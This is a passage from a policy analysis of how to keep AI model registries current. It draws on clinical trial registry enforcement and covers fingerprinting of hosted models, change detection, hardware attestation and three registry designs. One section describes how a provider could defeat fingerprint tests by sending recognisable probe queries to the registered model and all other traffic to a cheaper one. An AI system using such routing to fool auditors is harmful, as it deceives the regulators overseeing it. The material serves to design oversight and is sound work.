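| Software scans inside organisations | AI tools that nobody declared, and the version names they call | Staff's own phones and accounts; systems that keep no logs | The organisation's consent or a right of entry; limits on reading staff messages |

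Cloud records and supplier bills would be the most useful for a hosted model, because using one always leaves a trace on a server and usually an invoice. Procurement notices take almost no effort to check and would cover public hospitals, though they would probably name LetterBrief rather than Calder. Incident reports don't reliably show how many deployments exist, but every report about an unregistered product confirms an omission. If LetterBrief's maker had never filed, the pharmacist's call would have exposed the product.

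Open-weight models are the hardest to trace because download counts are a poor measure of use. A thousand downloads could come from a thousand hospitals or from one engineer's automated tests, and every hospital in a group could run the model from a single download.

An organisation's software logs may be the best evidence of which AI models it uses. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that reads the records companies keep to debug their AI products, which show which process called which model. The program would register any system it didn't recognise, using temporary read-only credentials and without collecting prompts or source code. The proposal is largely conceptual, and some of its authors work for vendors and consultancies that could profit from it. The program would also miss models that an engineer calls through a personal account without keeping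 logs, which the paper describes as one way undeclared systems arise.

A regulator who combines several sources can also use their overlaps to estimate coverage by capture-recapture, as long as the sources are reasonably independent.

### Testing from outside which version a service runs

A second list can show that LetterBrief exists, but not whether it still runs the version listed in its registry entry. An official can test that with only an ordinary customer's access, by sending the service questions and studying its answers. By contrast, officials who want full access to a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act must show that the access is necessary and proportionate, and can expect delays.

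*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, designed for regulators by researchers at PEReN, a French government centre, and at French public research institutes. It relies on language models being bad at producing random sequences, each in a different way. When asked for a random string of the words "car" and "sun", a model usually favours one word strongly at each step. Its weights, system instructions and settings all affect which one.

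To build a reference collection, the regulator asks each known configuration about 300 times for a random sequence of two chosen words. She converts each sequence to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics from it, 31 of them from a set of NIST tests for random number generators. She then trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to match these statistics to configurations. To check a service later, she sends it the same request 32 times. The classifier picks the most likely model, then the most likely configuration of that model. A further step tests whether the service might be running something outside the collection.

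Richardeau and colleagues tested the method on 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, varying the system instructions and the temperature (a sampling setting). They also included some compressed copies and five models with their refusal training removed. When every configuration was already in the collection, the method identified the right one 60 per cent of the time with eight queries, 77 per cent with 32 and 83 per cent with 64. LLMmap, an older method designed to recognise a model despite such changes, was right at most 33 per cent of the time.

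Most errors confused configurations of the same model, especially ones that differed only in their instructions. These errors matter a lot when checking whether LetterBrief's instructions have changed, but little when checking whether it runs Calder 4.2. The benchmark has no commercial closed models and no quiet updates like the one from Calder 4.1 to 4.2. The closest cases are the five models without refusal training, which the method identified 75 per cent of the time.

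Unfamiliar configurations were much harder to detect. The researchers left 23 of the 237 configurations out of the collection, and samples from these 23 made up 9.6 per cent of the test set. The method flagged 41 per cent of those samples as unknown (its recall), and only 23 per cent of all its flags were correct (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 66 per cent.

Those rates can be applied to 1,000 services, of which 96 run a configuration that the regulator has never seen:

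| What the service really runs | Services | Identified correctly | Flagged as unknown | Matched to a wrong configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known configuration | 904 | 620 | 133 | 151 |
| An unknown configuration | 96 | – | 39 | 57 |

The official gets 172 flags, of which 133 are false alarms, and she misses 57 of the 96 services she was looking for. Another 151 services have correct entries but results that disagree with them. If she followed up on those too, she would pursue 284 false leads. Following up would cost more than the queries themselves. Sending 32 queries to each service, with answers of up to 500 tokens, would cost about $200 at $12 per million tokens.

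The test is still useful for deciding where to look first. An official with time for 50 inquiries would find about 11 unknown configurations by checking flagged services, compared with about five by checking services at random. The test is less useful if undeclared changes are rare. With 10 unknown configurations among the 1,000 services and the same error rates, she would get about 150 flags, and four would be correct.

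### Noticing that something has changed

Identifying a service's configuration is harder than detecting that its behaviour has changed. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used on 189 endpoints compares each service with its own earlier behaviour, so the regulator doesn't need a reference collection. In a trial on deliberately altered models, it ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 88 and 67 per cent for two older methods. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $332 and $146 for the older methods.

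A regulator could compare the date of each alarm with the version history in the service's registry entry and query any change that the filer hadn't reported. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, 1,000 services would produce about 860 alarms a year, many of them perhaps caused by new server software, which filers don't have to report. The method also requires the service to return the probabilities of the words it generates. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, did so. Their later method, which uses prompts for which a model's likeliest answers are almost equally probable, needs only the access an ordinary customer has. Neither method can detect a service that has run the wrong version since the day it registered.

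To check whether a deployed model matches its registry entry, the regulator needs something to compare the model with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a hosted open-weight model with a trusted copy that the tester runs, to catch, for example, a host that substitutes a compressed version. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by comparing which tools they choose, and treats the result as strong evidence of identity rather than proof. It can't be used on a closed model unless the tester has access to a genuine instance. Researchers have also begun to test resellers, as in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

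Calder's own service could be the reference for checking cloud companies that resell Calder 4.2, but nobody outside Calder has a reference for checking Calder itself. The regulator could create one by collecting a fingerprint during the safety tests. Later checks would show whether customers are getting a model that behaves like the one the evaluators tested.

### Providers that try to defeat the tests

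These results depend on providers not trying to cheat. Richardeau and colleagues state this assumption and compare their fingerprint to a car's licence plate, which criminals can forge but which still identifies most cars. A request for a random string of "car" and "sun" is easy to recognise, so a dishonest provider could send such requests to the registered model and everything else to a cheaper one, and still pass the test. If the provider answered with a true random number generator instead, the sequences would look too random for a language model and reveal the cheating. The researchers call the general problem unsolved.

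One aim of the rank-based test is to use queries that resemble normal traffic, which are harder to single out. An official can also vary the timing of her queries and use accounts that don't identify her. These precautions make cheating harder but not impossible, so a passed test supports an entry but can't prove it.

### Signed statements from the hardware

Some chips can produce stronger evidence through hardware attestation. The chip measures the software that starts on it and signs the result with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature, and the server's operator can't forge it without breaking the chip's protections.

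*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this could identify a secret model. The provider runs the model on a protected server with a suitable graphics chip, such as NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin. The program that serves the model is open source, so outsiders can read what it does. It computes a hash of the weights as it loads them and includes it in the signed statement. The regulator compares this hash with the one on Calder's entry for 4.2 without seeing the weights. Outsiders could then check a hosted model's hash, which they otherwise can't do.

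As *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, the approach moves trust from the provider to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware must be secure and whose chips must resist physical snooping. It also works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A provider could attest one server and send most customers to another, unless the signed statement is tied to each customer's connection.

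The alternatives are worse for this purpose. A receipt signed by the provider is only a statement from the party being checked. A full cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given answer needs no trusted chip, but the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce the proof as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. Such systems also prove a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, so an honest provider can sometimes fail the check.

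*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a method for models that run on phones and laptops, in which a protected part of the device's chip checks a random selection of the model's layers while the model runs. The method is meant to stop theft and tampering, but a regulator could use a similar check when there is no server to test.

### Models that never leave the company

The outside tests can't reach a model that a developer uses only internally, and the law may not require the developer to register it. An inspector with a right of entry can hash the weight files loaded on the company's servers and compare the hashes with the company's filings or internal list. She can check access logs to see which teams and programs call each version and since when, which would settle when a model went from testing into regular use. She can also ask staff what a version is for, since the hashes don't show this.

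She can also check whether the company's list accounts for all its computing. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logged training runs and model use add up to 6.9 million, about 4 per cent is unexplained. Some of that will be idle time or repairs. The gap could easily conceal a small model, but a large one serving thousands of agents all day would be difficult to hide.

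An inspection covers one moment, and how much it finds depends on how much warning the company gets. In 2008 the FDA could arrive unannounced at American drug factories but didn't do so abroad. It couldn't force a foreign device factory to let its inspectors in, although it could block that factory's products at the border. A developer can shut down an unlisted model in minutes, so inspectors should ask for logs that begin well before the developer knew they were coming. They should check those logs against records kept by the cloud company or data centre.

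## Penalties, market access and publicity as reasons to keep records right

When inspectors or outside tests find a missing or wrong entry, the regulator needs a way to make the filer correct it, and a way to get other filers to keep their entries right without being caught first. Governments and others have tried fining filers, withholding something they want, such as publication or payment, and naming them in public. Sponsors on ClinicalTrials.gov have faced all three, mostly over the duty to post a trial's results within a year of the end of its main data collection. Posting results takes far more work than correcting a status field, so the same pressure might work better on simple updates.

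### Fines that the FDA has never imposed

If a sponsor misses the deadline for reporting results, the FDA can send a preliminary notice that gives it 30 days to comply. If the sponsor still doesn't comply, the agency can publish a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine for each further day. The legal maximum was set at $10,000 a day and has risen with inflation to $14,724, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. At that rate, a month of fines for one trial could total about $440,000.

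By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013 over the duty to report clinical trial results, but had fined nobody, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026). DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre estimated in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

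The FDA's letters seem to work on the sponsors who receive them. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a report by the campaign group UAEM, cites the FDA's 2023 statement to Congress that over 90 per cent of sponsors sent a preliminary notice, and all those sent a formal one, then supplied the missing information. Sponsors in general report at a far lower rate, though the FDA chose whom to write to and some recipients may have been about to file anyway.

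However, few sponsors get a letter. The total number of letters rose from 92 in February 2023 to 232 in April 2026, or about 44 a year. In March 2026 the FDA linked more than 3,000 trials to missing or incomplete results, so an overdue trial had roughly a 1 in 70 chance of prompting a letter in any given year. A sponsor that waits for a letter before filing pays nothing for the delay.

The next step, from preliminary to formal notice, is slow too. The seven dated formal notices in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list came between 9 and 25 months after the preliminary notices, whose dates are in the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*. The median gap was 13 months.

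Sponsors as a whole have improved little. Of the 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019, 40.9 per cent had reported on time and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. Trials sponsored by the US government were least often on time, at 31.4 per cent. CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* put the on-time share at 39.5 per cent overall and 45.2 per cent for companies by January 2021. The on-time share recovers slowly because a late report always counts as late, so the share with no results is a better guide. It was 36.2 per cent in September 2019, and an internal analysis by the FDA (2026) put it at 29.6 per cent. The two analyses used different methods, which could account for part of the drop.

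To explain why it holds back, the FDA told Congress that its other inspection work might matter more to public health. It also says it prefers voluntary compliance because legal action is expensive. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, point out that the FDA must first gather evidence that the law covers a trial. Fewer than 15 per cent of the registered studies that began between 2017 and early 2023 appear to be covered. The Supreme Court's decision in SEC v. Jarkesy may also have made fines harder to impose. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov Recent Action May Signal Increased Attention from FDA on Trial Data* (2025) says the decision could affect agencies' power to levy penalties through their own procedures.

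On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a milder step and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By July it still listed eight formal notices and no fines. In October it sent letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*), though it is unclear whether these were preliminary or formal notices. The FDA did not share details of the March messages (Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't work out how many of the 3,000 trials have since gained results. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the campaign, had left by mid-November (Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

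A fine deters roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. Even if the FDA had fined every sponsor it wrote to for one day at the full rate, a 1 in 70 chance of paying $14,724 would have meant an expected fine of about $210. A $500 fine charged to four of every five late filers has an expected value of $400. An AI registry's own software can detect a missed confirmation the day it happens, so a small automatic charge would probably achieve more than a large one that officials rarely use. The software can't detect an unregistered deployment or a false confirmation, so those cases still need inspectors and heavier penalties.

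### Journals and payers as gatekeepers

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish unregistered trials. This should be a powerful threat, because researchers need publications. The share of published trials that were registered roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, but the 2007 law took effect in the same period, so the journals' policy can't be credited with the whole increase.

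The journals' own effect is easier to see in fields that the law doesn't cover. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* cites a study by Azar and colleagues of 953 trials in such fields, published in 254 journals in 2016 and 2017, more than a decade after the journals' rule began. Researchers had not registered 55 per cent of the trials in rehabilitation, 52 per cent in surgery, 48 per cent in psychology and 43 per cent in nutrition. A researcher can presumably take an unregistered trial to a journal that doesn't require registration.

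Coverage was much better where drug approval was at stake. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* describes a study of 183 trials behind heart and diabetes drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, and 83 per cent of those trials were registered. They differ from the other trials in many ways, including their sponsors' money and staff, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the law.

Requiring registration before payment could be more effective than requiring it before publication. HHS OIG's *FDA's Approval Status of Drugs Paid for by Medicaid* found that 26 per cent of the drug codes paid for in 2008 by Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, were missing from the National Drug Code Directory. Another 12 per cent were listed without an approved application number. Some of the missing codes may have belonged to discontinued or pending products, which the FDA kept in separate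 files. The inspectors recommended changing the rules to make manufacturers list approved drugs before Medicaid paid for them. The FDA generally agreed that it should improve the Directory, and Medicaid's managers left the matter to the FDA.

Such a rule would give firms a strong reason to add entries but none to remove or correct them. Medicare's payments for the generic arthritis drugs are an example of this danger. A payer that checks registry entries should therefore also check when the filer last confirmed them.

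Research funders can withhold money too. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, had held back new funding from only two investigators by April 2023. But it checks for late filers with an automated quarterly report, and by February 2023 it had sent 317 warning letters, compared with 92 from the FDA by then. After auditors found that over half of 72 NIH-funded trials had reported late or not at all, the agency told senators that its grants system now blocks awards until investigators deal with overdue results.

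The FDA has not used what may be its strongest means of enforcement. Companies that apply to sell a product must certify that they have met the registry's requirements, but the agency told Congress that missing results would not stop it from approving the product. UAEM argues that the rules require companies to comply before approval.

### What could serve as a gate for AI

An AI regulator could make registration a condition of something that providers or deployers need. None of the options below has a record comparable to the journals', so their reach has to be inferred.

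| Gate | What an unregistered user or product would lose | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Payment from public bodies | Private buyers; free tools; AI features added to software already bought |
| Access to hosted models | An account with the provider or cloud company | Organisations that run open-weight models themselves; clients behind a reseller's account |
| Liability insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | Organisations without cover; changes made between yearly renewals |

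Procurement is the easiest place to start because governments can write the condition into their own contracts. If 140 of Calder 4's 700 deployments are in public bodies, a procurement condition would reach a fifth of them. A condition on model access could reach almost all of the 700, but only if Calder knows who the end users are. The software firms' 600 clients have no accounts of their own, so Calder would have to require a separate access key for each one. It has no commercial reason to do this if a rival will sell without one, so the duty to require separate keys would have to apply to all providers.

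If the cloud company cut off a hospital's access because a confirmation was late, LetterBrief would stop working in the middle of a clinic. Providers could instead check registration when a customer opens an account or renews a contract, and leave running systems alone. Similarly, an insurer that refused a claim because an entry was out of date could leave an injured patient without compensation, so a higher premium is a safer penalty.

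### Naming late filers in public

Researchers at Oxford have run public trackers of missing trial results since 2016, when *The TrialsTracker* found no results for 45.2 per cent of 25,927 trials. Their American site, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists trials with their sponsors and how many days overdue each is. It also ranks sponsors and shows the fines the government could have imposed. The site was still running in November 2026.

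The best evidence that publicity works comes from Britain. In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons' Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies. He told them to post their missing drug trial results on the EU register by the summer, and warned that persistent offenders might have to explain themselves at a public hearing. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) used Oxford's EU tracker to follow 20 universities in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*. The average university had posted results for 29 per cent of its trials with results due in October 2018 and 91 per cent in June 2021.

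The 29 per cent figure gives a university with one due trial the same weight as one with 61. Counting all the trials together gives 119 of 232 (51 per cent) in 2018 and 737 of 796 (93 per cent) in 2021, a smaller but still large rise. The number of due trials also more than tripled in under three years. The tracker counts a trial as due only after its sponsor has marked it as completed. New completions alone could hardly explain the increase, so universities were probably also correcting old entries that still showed finished trials as ongoing.

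That way of counting also lets a sponsor avoid appearing overdue by never marking a trial as completed, so a tracker that relies on filers' own entries can reward outdated ones. An AI tracker that ranked deployers by late confirmations would likewise miss those that had never registered, unless someone checked it against a second list.

Keestra and colleagues had no comparison group, and campaigners were pressing universities over the same period. They found that in October 2020 the universities had posted results for only 10.2 per cent of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry the MPs' letters had not mentioned. Universities had no legal duty to post many of those results, so this is only weak evidence that the improvement was confined to what the MPs had asked for.

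A tracker without political backing seems to achieve less. The American site went live in 2018, and DeVito and colleagues found that the share of results reported on time had stopped improving by July of that year. Some American universities improved after UAEM published report cards on them, with Columbia rising from 16.7 per cent in 2019 to 100 per cent in 2021 and Northwestern from 30 to 100. However, UAEM was judging its own campaign, and a lawsuit over missing results was under way at the time.

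Private feedback has had small effects. Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, sent investigators at a Berlin hospital individual reports on 155 trials. Many recipients found the reports useful, but a year later investigators had added publication links for six trials and posted results for one of those. The trials had ended between 2014 and 2017, which may have made them harder to follow up. Franzen and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of email reminders, in which sponsors posted results for 24 per cent of the trials in the reminder group and 14 per cent of the others.

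A published notice can hurt a company even if it never pays a fine. Morgan Lewis warns that publicly traded companies may have to disclose such notices to investors. In December 2023 the FDA also began publishing its preliminary notices, as UAEM had asked, and said this might encourage more sponsors to comply.

### What an entry should keep secret

Public trackers depend on public entries, but some registries keep many of theirs confidential. Of the 40,655 chemicals that companies reported as active when the US reset its chemical inventory, 7,757, or 19 per cent, are in the confidential portion, according to *The Updated TSCA Inventory*. Companies refer to these in filings by an accession number and a generic name, so someone who lives beside a factory may be unable to find out exactly what it makes. The EU will keep police and migration entries in a closed part of its AI database, and the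 US administration has refused to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

One hidden field can prevent outside checks. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't publish whether a trial is part of a company's application to the FDA, which sometimes determines whether the law covers the trial. DeVito and colleagues had to leave trials that depend on this field out of their count. Outsiders can't tell whether the sponsors of those trials are breaking the law, even if they are years late in reporting results.

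Companies and hospitals have good reasons to keep some facts private. A full public list of Calder 4's deployments would reveal its customers' names to rivals and show attackers which hospitals run a version with a known weakness. But much of our knowledge of errors in trial and device registries comes from outsiders who downloaded the data.

A registry can divide each entry into a public part and a part that only the regulator sees, with one identifier for both:

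| Subject | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, maker, purpose, whether still on sale | System instructions and settings |
| Version | Name, and the dates it was in service | Test data that the provider has not published |
| Deployments | Number by sector and region; names of public bodies, except where secrecy protects security | Names of private organisations; sites; emergency contacts |
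| Accuracy | Dates of the last confirmation and last inspection | Inspectors' notes |

Published counts can still identify an organisation. If only one hospital in a region uses LetterBrief, a count of one identifies it, so the registry would have to merge small regions before publishing. Publishing confirmation dates without names would let outsiders calculate what share of deployments is overdue, but not check whether any particular entry is true. Hospital staff could check their own hospital's entry if the registry let each organisation's employees look up its record. A hospital pharmacist, for example, is better placed than any researcher to notice that the entry lists the wrong version.

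Filers will probably ask for more secrecy than they need. When First Wave Biopharma wrote to the FDA about its overdue results, it said the letter was exempt from public disclosure. A regulator can ask why each field should be hidden and set a date for the secrecy to end. For most details about a hosted version, that could be soon after the provider shuts it down.

### Costs to small firms and false reassurance

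The main objection to strict enforcement is that it falls hardest on small organisations. DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most trials had almost 12 times the odds of reporting on time that the smallest had. Two of the FDA's eight formal notices went to individual doctors. A daily fine of $14,724 would matter little to a large drug company but could close a clinic, so officials may be reluctant to impose it. Fines that rise with a filer's revenue would be easier to defend and therefore a more credible threat.

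Much of the work comes before anyone files. If each of Calder 4's 700 deployers spent 3.3 hours reading an AI rule, as EPA expected of processors in the chemical reset, they would spend 2,310 hours in total. If only Calder's 120 direct customers read the rule and the 20 software firms filed for their clients, the total would fall to 396 hours. The clients would still have to tell their software firm what they use the product for. Exempting low-risk uses would reduce the work further, but it would bring back the problem of filers who misjudge their own risk.

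Many late filers are also confused or forgetful. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque that sponsors often don't know they have to post results or lose track of the deadline, and suggested periodic reminders. Interviews with trial staff, cited by Califf and colleagues, also identified confusion about the rules as the main obstacle, and found that prompt communication and a central office with filing experience helped most. For a hospital with one AI entry, a reminder with a link to the right form would probably do more than a threat.

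The other objection is that registration can make people feel safer than they should. Some foreign drug factories registered with the FDA because buyers mistook registration for approval, and that mistake is easier to make if a hospital may buy only registered products. Officials can mislead themselves too. The FDA told Congress that its inspections had found a very high level of compliance with the trial registry's rules, at a time when, according to UAEM, over 20 per cent of trials lacked results. Perfect records would not have protected the patients in the Calder case either, because a correct entry for version 4.2 contains no information about decimal commas.

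Leaving products unregistered would not make them safer, but the registry can state what it has checked. Each public entry could be labelled "filed by the maker, not inspected" until an inspector verifies it, and then show the date and scope of the inspection. A hospital that sees "not inspected" would know that it still has to test the product on its own letters.

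## Registry designs for AI models that stay current

Labels and fines can't keep a registry accurate if its rules don't specify when filers must update an entry. Published proposals for AI model registries describe in detail what an entry should contain but are much vaguer about what happens after the first filing.

### What published proposals specify about updates

In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers of models at or slightly above GPT-4's level should describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. Developers would keep the weights and training files. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, and a deceptive filing would lead at least to de-registration. The proposal doesn't cover versions, updates or retirements, so Calder could file once for Calder 4 and never update the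 entry. De-registration would also punish customers. If officials de-registered Calder 4 over a false statement, every hospital that kept using LetterBrief would be breaking the law.

McKernon and colleagues proposed a more detailed design, in which developers would register a model before public release if it crossed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ training operations. They rejected licences and compulsory safety tests, partly because methods for evaluating models were still immature. Later versions of a registered model would join the same "family". A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by about 20 per cent in size, training computation, training data or score on a test of some dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name. A family would stay open to new versions for two years, although the paper gives three years in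 another passage.

McKernon and colleagues also proposed that developers confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They thought that the quarterly reports the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would put constant pressure on companies, and that entries updated only once a year would go out of date.

Calder 4.2 is no larger than 4.1, so Calder would report only the new model's name, and the proposal sets no deadline for that. If Calder waited for the twice-yearly check and changed versions four times a year, the version on the entry would be out of date 57 per cent of the time. Test results would come from the family's most capable member, so an official might find none for 4.2. Business users would have to check that a model is on the registry, but the registry wouldn't record who they are, so the official would have no list of hospitals to call.

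Some newer rules tie reporting to events. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models send a safety report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when they release a powerful model. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must also report within five days of a confirmed update and refresh the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If every version change counted as an update, the five-day deadline would leave the information out of date only about 5 per cent of the time.

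New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to renew their disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if ownership or any reported detail changes materially. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires three named contacts, which helps when one of them leaves. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty as $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or to correct false information. But the statement describes the company rather than its models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are exempt, so neither LetterBrief's maker nor the two cloud companies would have to file.

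The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. The bill's own definition covers significant changes in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Minor formatting changes, such as dropping decimal commas, would not qualify.

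Proposals also differ on when an entry should begin. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes a plan by the researcher Lorenz for a German national register limited to systems that are or have been in use. Lorenz had found that only a quarter of the systems on an existing German list, MaKI, were operational. The Dutch register accepts systems before deployment, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has joined others in arguing for early entries so that citizens can have a say in time. A "planned" label that expires after a year would allow early entries without filling the list with abandoned projects.

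In *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI*, Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues (2025) built a digital "passport" for hospital AI as part of a project on heart failure tools. The passport records the model, where it runs and who changed the record, and exports this information as a signed, machine-readable file. Their work shows that much of this paperwork can be automated, but they report no test of how well passports stay current once a hospital uses them.

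A separate group of proposals covers AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's two-tier plan, in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier and full registration adds a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent causes harm. The paper goes further by proposing to tie each agent to a legally responsible person and a record of what it may do, so that software could block any act outside that record. The industry already runs directories of agents, but mainly to help software find and connect to them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five of these directories.

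### Three designs

The three designs below are new combinations of features that older registries have tried. Their accuracy figures are calculated, not measured. The audit samples assume a country where 30 providers each sell three lines of models and 300 high-risk deployers use each line. The resulting total of 27,000 high-risk deployments across 90 lines is probably too high, since few lines would be as popular as Calder 4.

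| | Design A: yearly return | Design B: automatic notices | Design C: notices plus deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers | Providers | Providers, high-risk deployers or their suppliers, large hosting companies |
| Trigger | 31 January | Every version change, plus a monthly confirmation | As in B; deployers at the start and end of use and every quarter; hosting companies every quarter |
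| Fields | Company, registration number, three contacts, product lines, current version, past year's versions with dates, test results | A's fields, plus hashes, parent model, hosting companies, exact start and end times | B's fields, plus deployer, supplier, product, purpose, sites, emergency contact, start and end dates |
| Status labels | On sale; closed to new users; contract customers only; shut down; weights published, support ended | A's labels, plus "unconfirmed" | B's labels for versions; in use, paused, ended or unconfirmed for deployments |
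| Yearly audit | All 90 lines | 48 lines at random | 48 lines and 320 deployments at random |
| Penalty | $1,000 a day for a late return | $500 charged automatically for a late confirmation; a share of turnover for a false notice | B's penalties; for deployers, a reminder first, then a small charge |

Design A requires the least work from everyone. Large providers would probably file on time, since the largest trial sponsors had confirmed 92 per cent of their entries within the past year. Each return lists the past year's versions, so the history would be complete by the following January, which is soon enough to count models but too late for a recall.

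Design B automates registry updates, so they don't depend on people remembering a date. Suppose Calder switches the name calder-4 from version 4.1 to 4.2. Its release software, the program that puts new versions into service, computes the hash of the new weights and writes a notice listing the hash, the time and the companies that will host the model. It signs the notice with a key that only Calder holds. The registry's software checks the signature against a public key that Calder has deposited, then adds the notice to a log without erasing the old ones.

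Software developers already use signatures this way. Maven Central, a large public library of software packages, requires a signature on every item, according to *AgentHub* (2025). *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that produces a signed bill of materials for a newly trained model and lets anyone check a file's hash against it. The prototype signs everything with one shared key, so a registry would need to give each provider its own key.

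Officials could also prove that nobody has tampered with the log. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a log arranged as a tree of hashes, which combine into one short code for the whole log. If the registry published that code every day, anyone who had saved an earlier code could show that an old notice had since been changed or removed. Checking one notice among a million takes about 20 steps.

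On the first of each month, Calder's software would check which weights are loaded on its servers and send their hashes to the registry as a confirmation. If none arrives, the registry changes the label to "unconfirmed" and charges $500, but the model keeps running. The confirmation also catches lost notices. If one notice in 20 fails to arrive, the registry would list the wrong version an extra 5 per cent of the time without monthly confirmations, and an extra 1 per cent or less with them.

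A notice should also include a hash of the provider's own system instructions for any consumer product. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash would reveal such changes without requiring the provider to publish the text. But an employee who bypassed the release software would also bypass the notice, so a regulator might not find out until the next monthly confirmation.

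Design C adds deployers, so a hospital or its software supplier would register each high-risk use before it starts. If LetterBrief's maker requests calder-4, the hospital's entry would give that name, and the registry would look up the version in Calder's dated notices. The hospital would then have to report only its own changes, such as a new purpose or contact, about 1.5 times a year. With quarterly confirmations, its entry would be out of date about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent if it also had to report version changes. If deployers confirmed at the same 61.6 per cent rate as the smallest trial sponsors, entries would be out of date about 30 per cent of the time. The sample of 320 deployments is based on that 30 per cent error rate.

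Every quarter, large hosting companies would send the regulator a confidential list of their business customers, with company registration numbers. Officials would compare the list with the registry and follow up on any differences. Deployers would have to register if their AI plays any part in a high-risk decision, because US agencies have used the narrower "principal basis" test to remove labels. Deployers that claim an exemption would file a one-line reason, so that officials could check a sample of the claims.

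| Feature | Designs | Evidence from older registries |
|---|---|---|
| Old values stay visible | A, B, C | ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of an entry |
| Company registration number | A, B, C | Without a shared number, the FDA couldn't match foreign factories across two databases |
| Notices sent by software | B, C | Trial sponsors took a median of 141 days to report by hand that a trial had ended |
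| "Unconfirmed" label | B, C | ClinicalTrials.gov labels neglected trials "unknown" without deleting them |
| Small automatic charge | B, C | The FDA may fine trial sponsors $14,724 a day but has never done so |
| Return to service by notice alone | B, C | EPA reactivates a chemical as soon as a company's notice arrives |
| Suppliers file for clients | C | Trial sponsors with more entries confirmed a larger share of them |
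| Quarterly reconciliation | C | A commercial price list exposed thousands of drugs missing from the FDA's directory |
| Random audit | B, C | A sample of 199 drug codes was enough to estimate how many were dead |

### One flaw under each design

Suppose all of Calder's customers use the name calder-4. The name refers to version 4.1 in January. Calder switches it to 4.2 in March and switches it three more times before the end of the year. Of the 700 deployments, 300 are high-risk. Sixty belong to Calder's direct customers and 240 to the clients of eight software firms. In May the pharmacist reports the missing decimal comma, and the official has to find all 300.

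Under design A, the registry still lists version 4.1, the version in the January return, which never had the fault. The official has to ask Calder for its customer list. She then has to ask all 20 software firms what their products do and who buys them, and ask the 100 other direct customers what they use the model for. She makes 121 inquiries before she can name the 300.

With Design B, she finds the right version at once. She can see that calder-4 has referred to 4.2 since early March, so she knows which patient records to check. She can see that two cloud companies also run it, but the registry doesn't list deployers, so she still has to make the same 121 inquiries.

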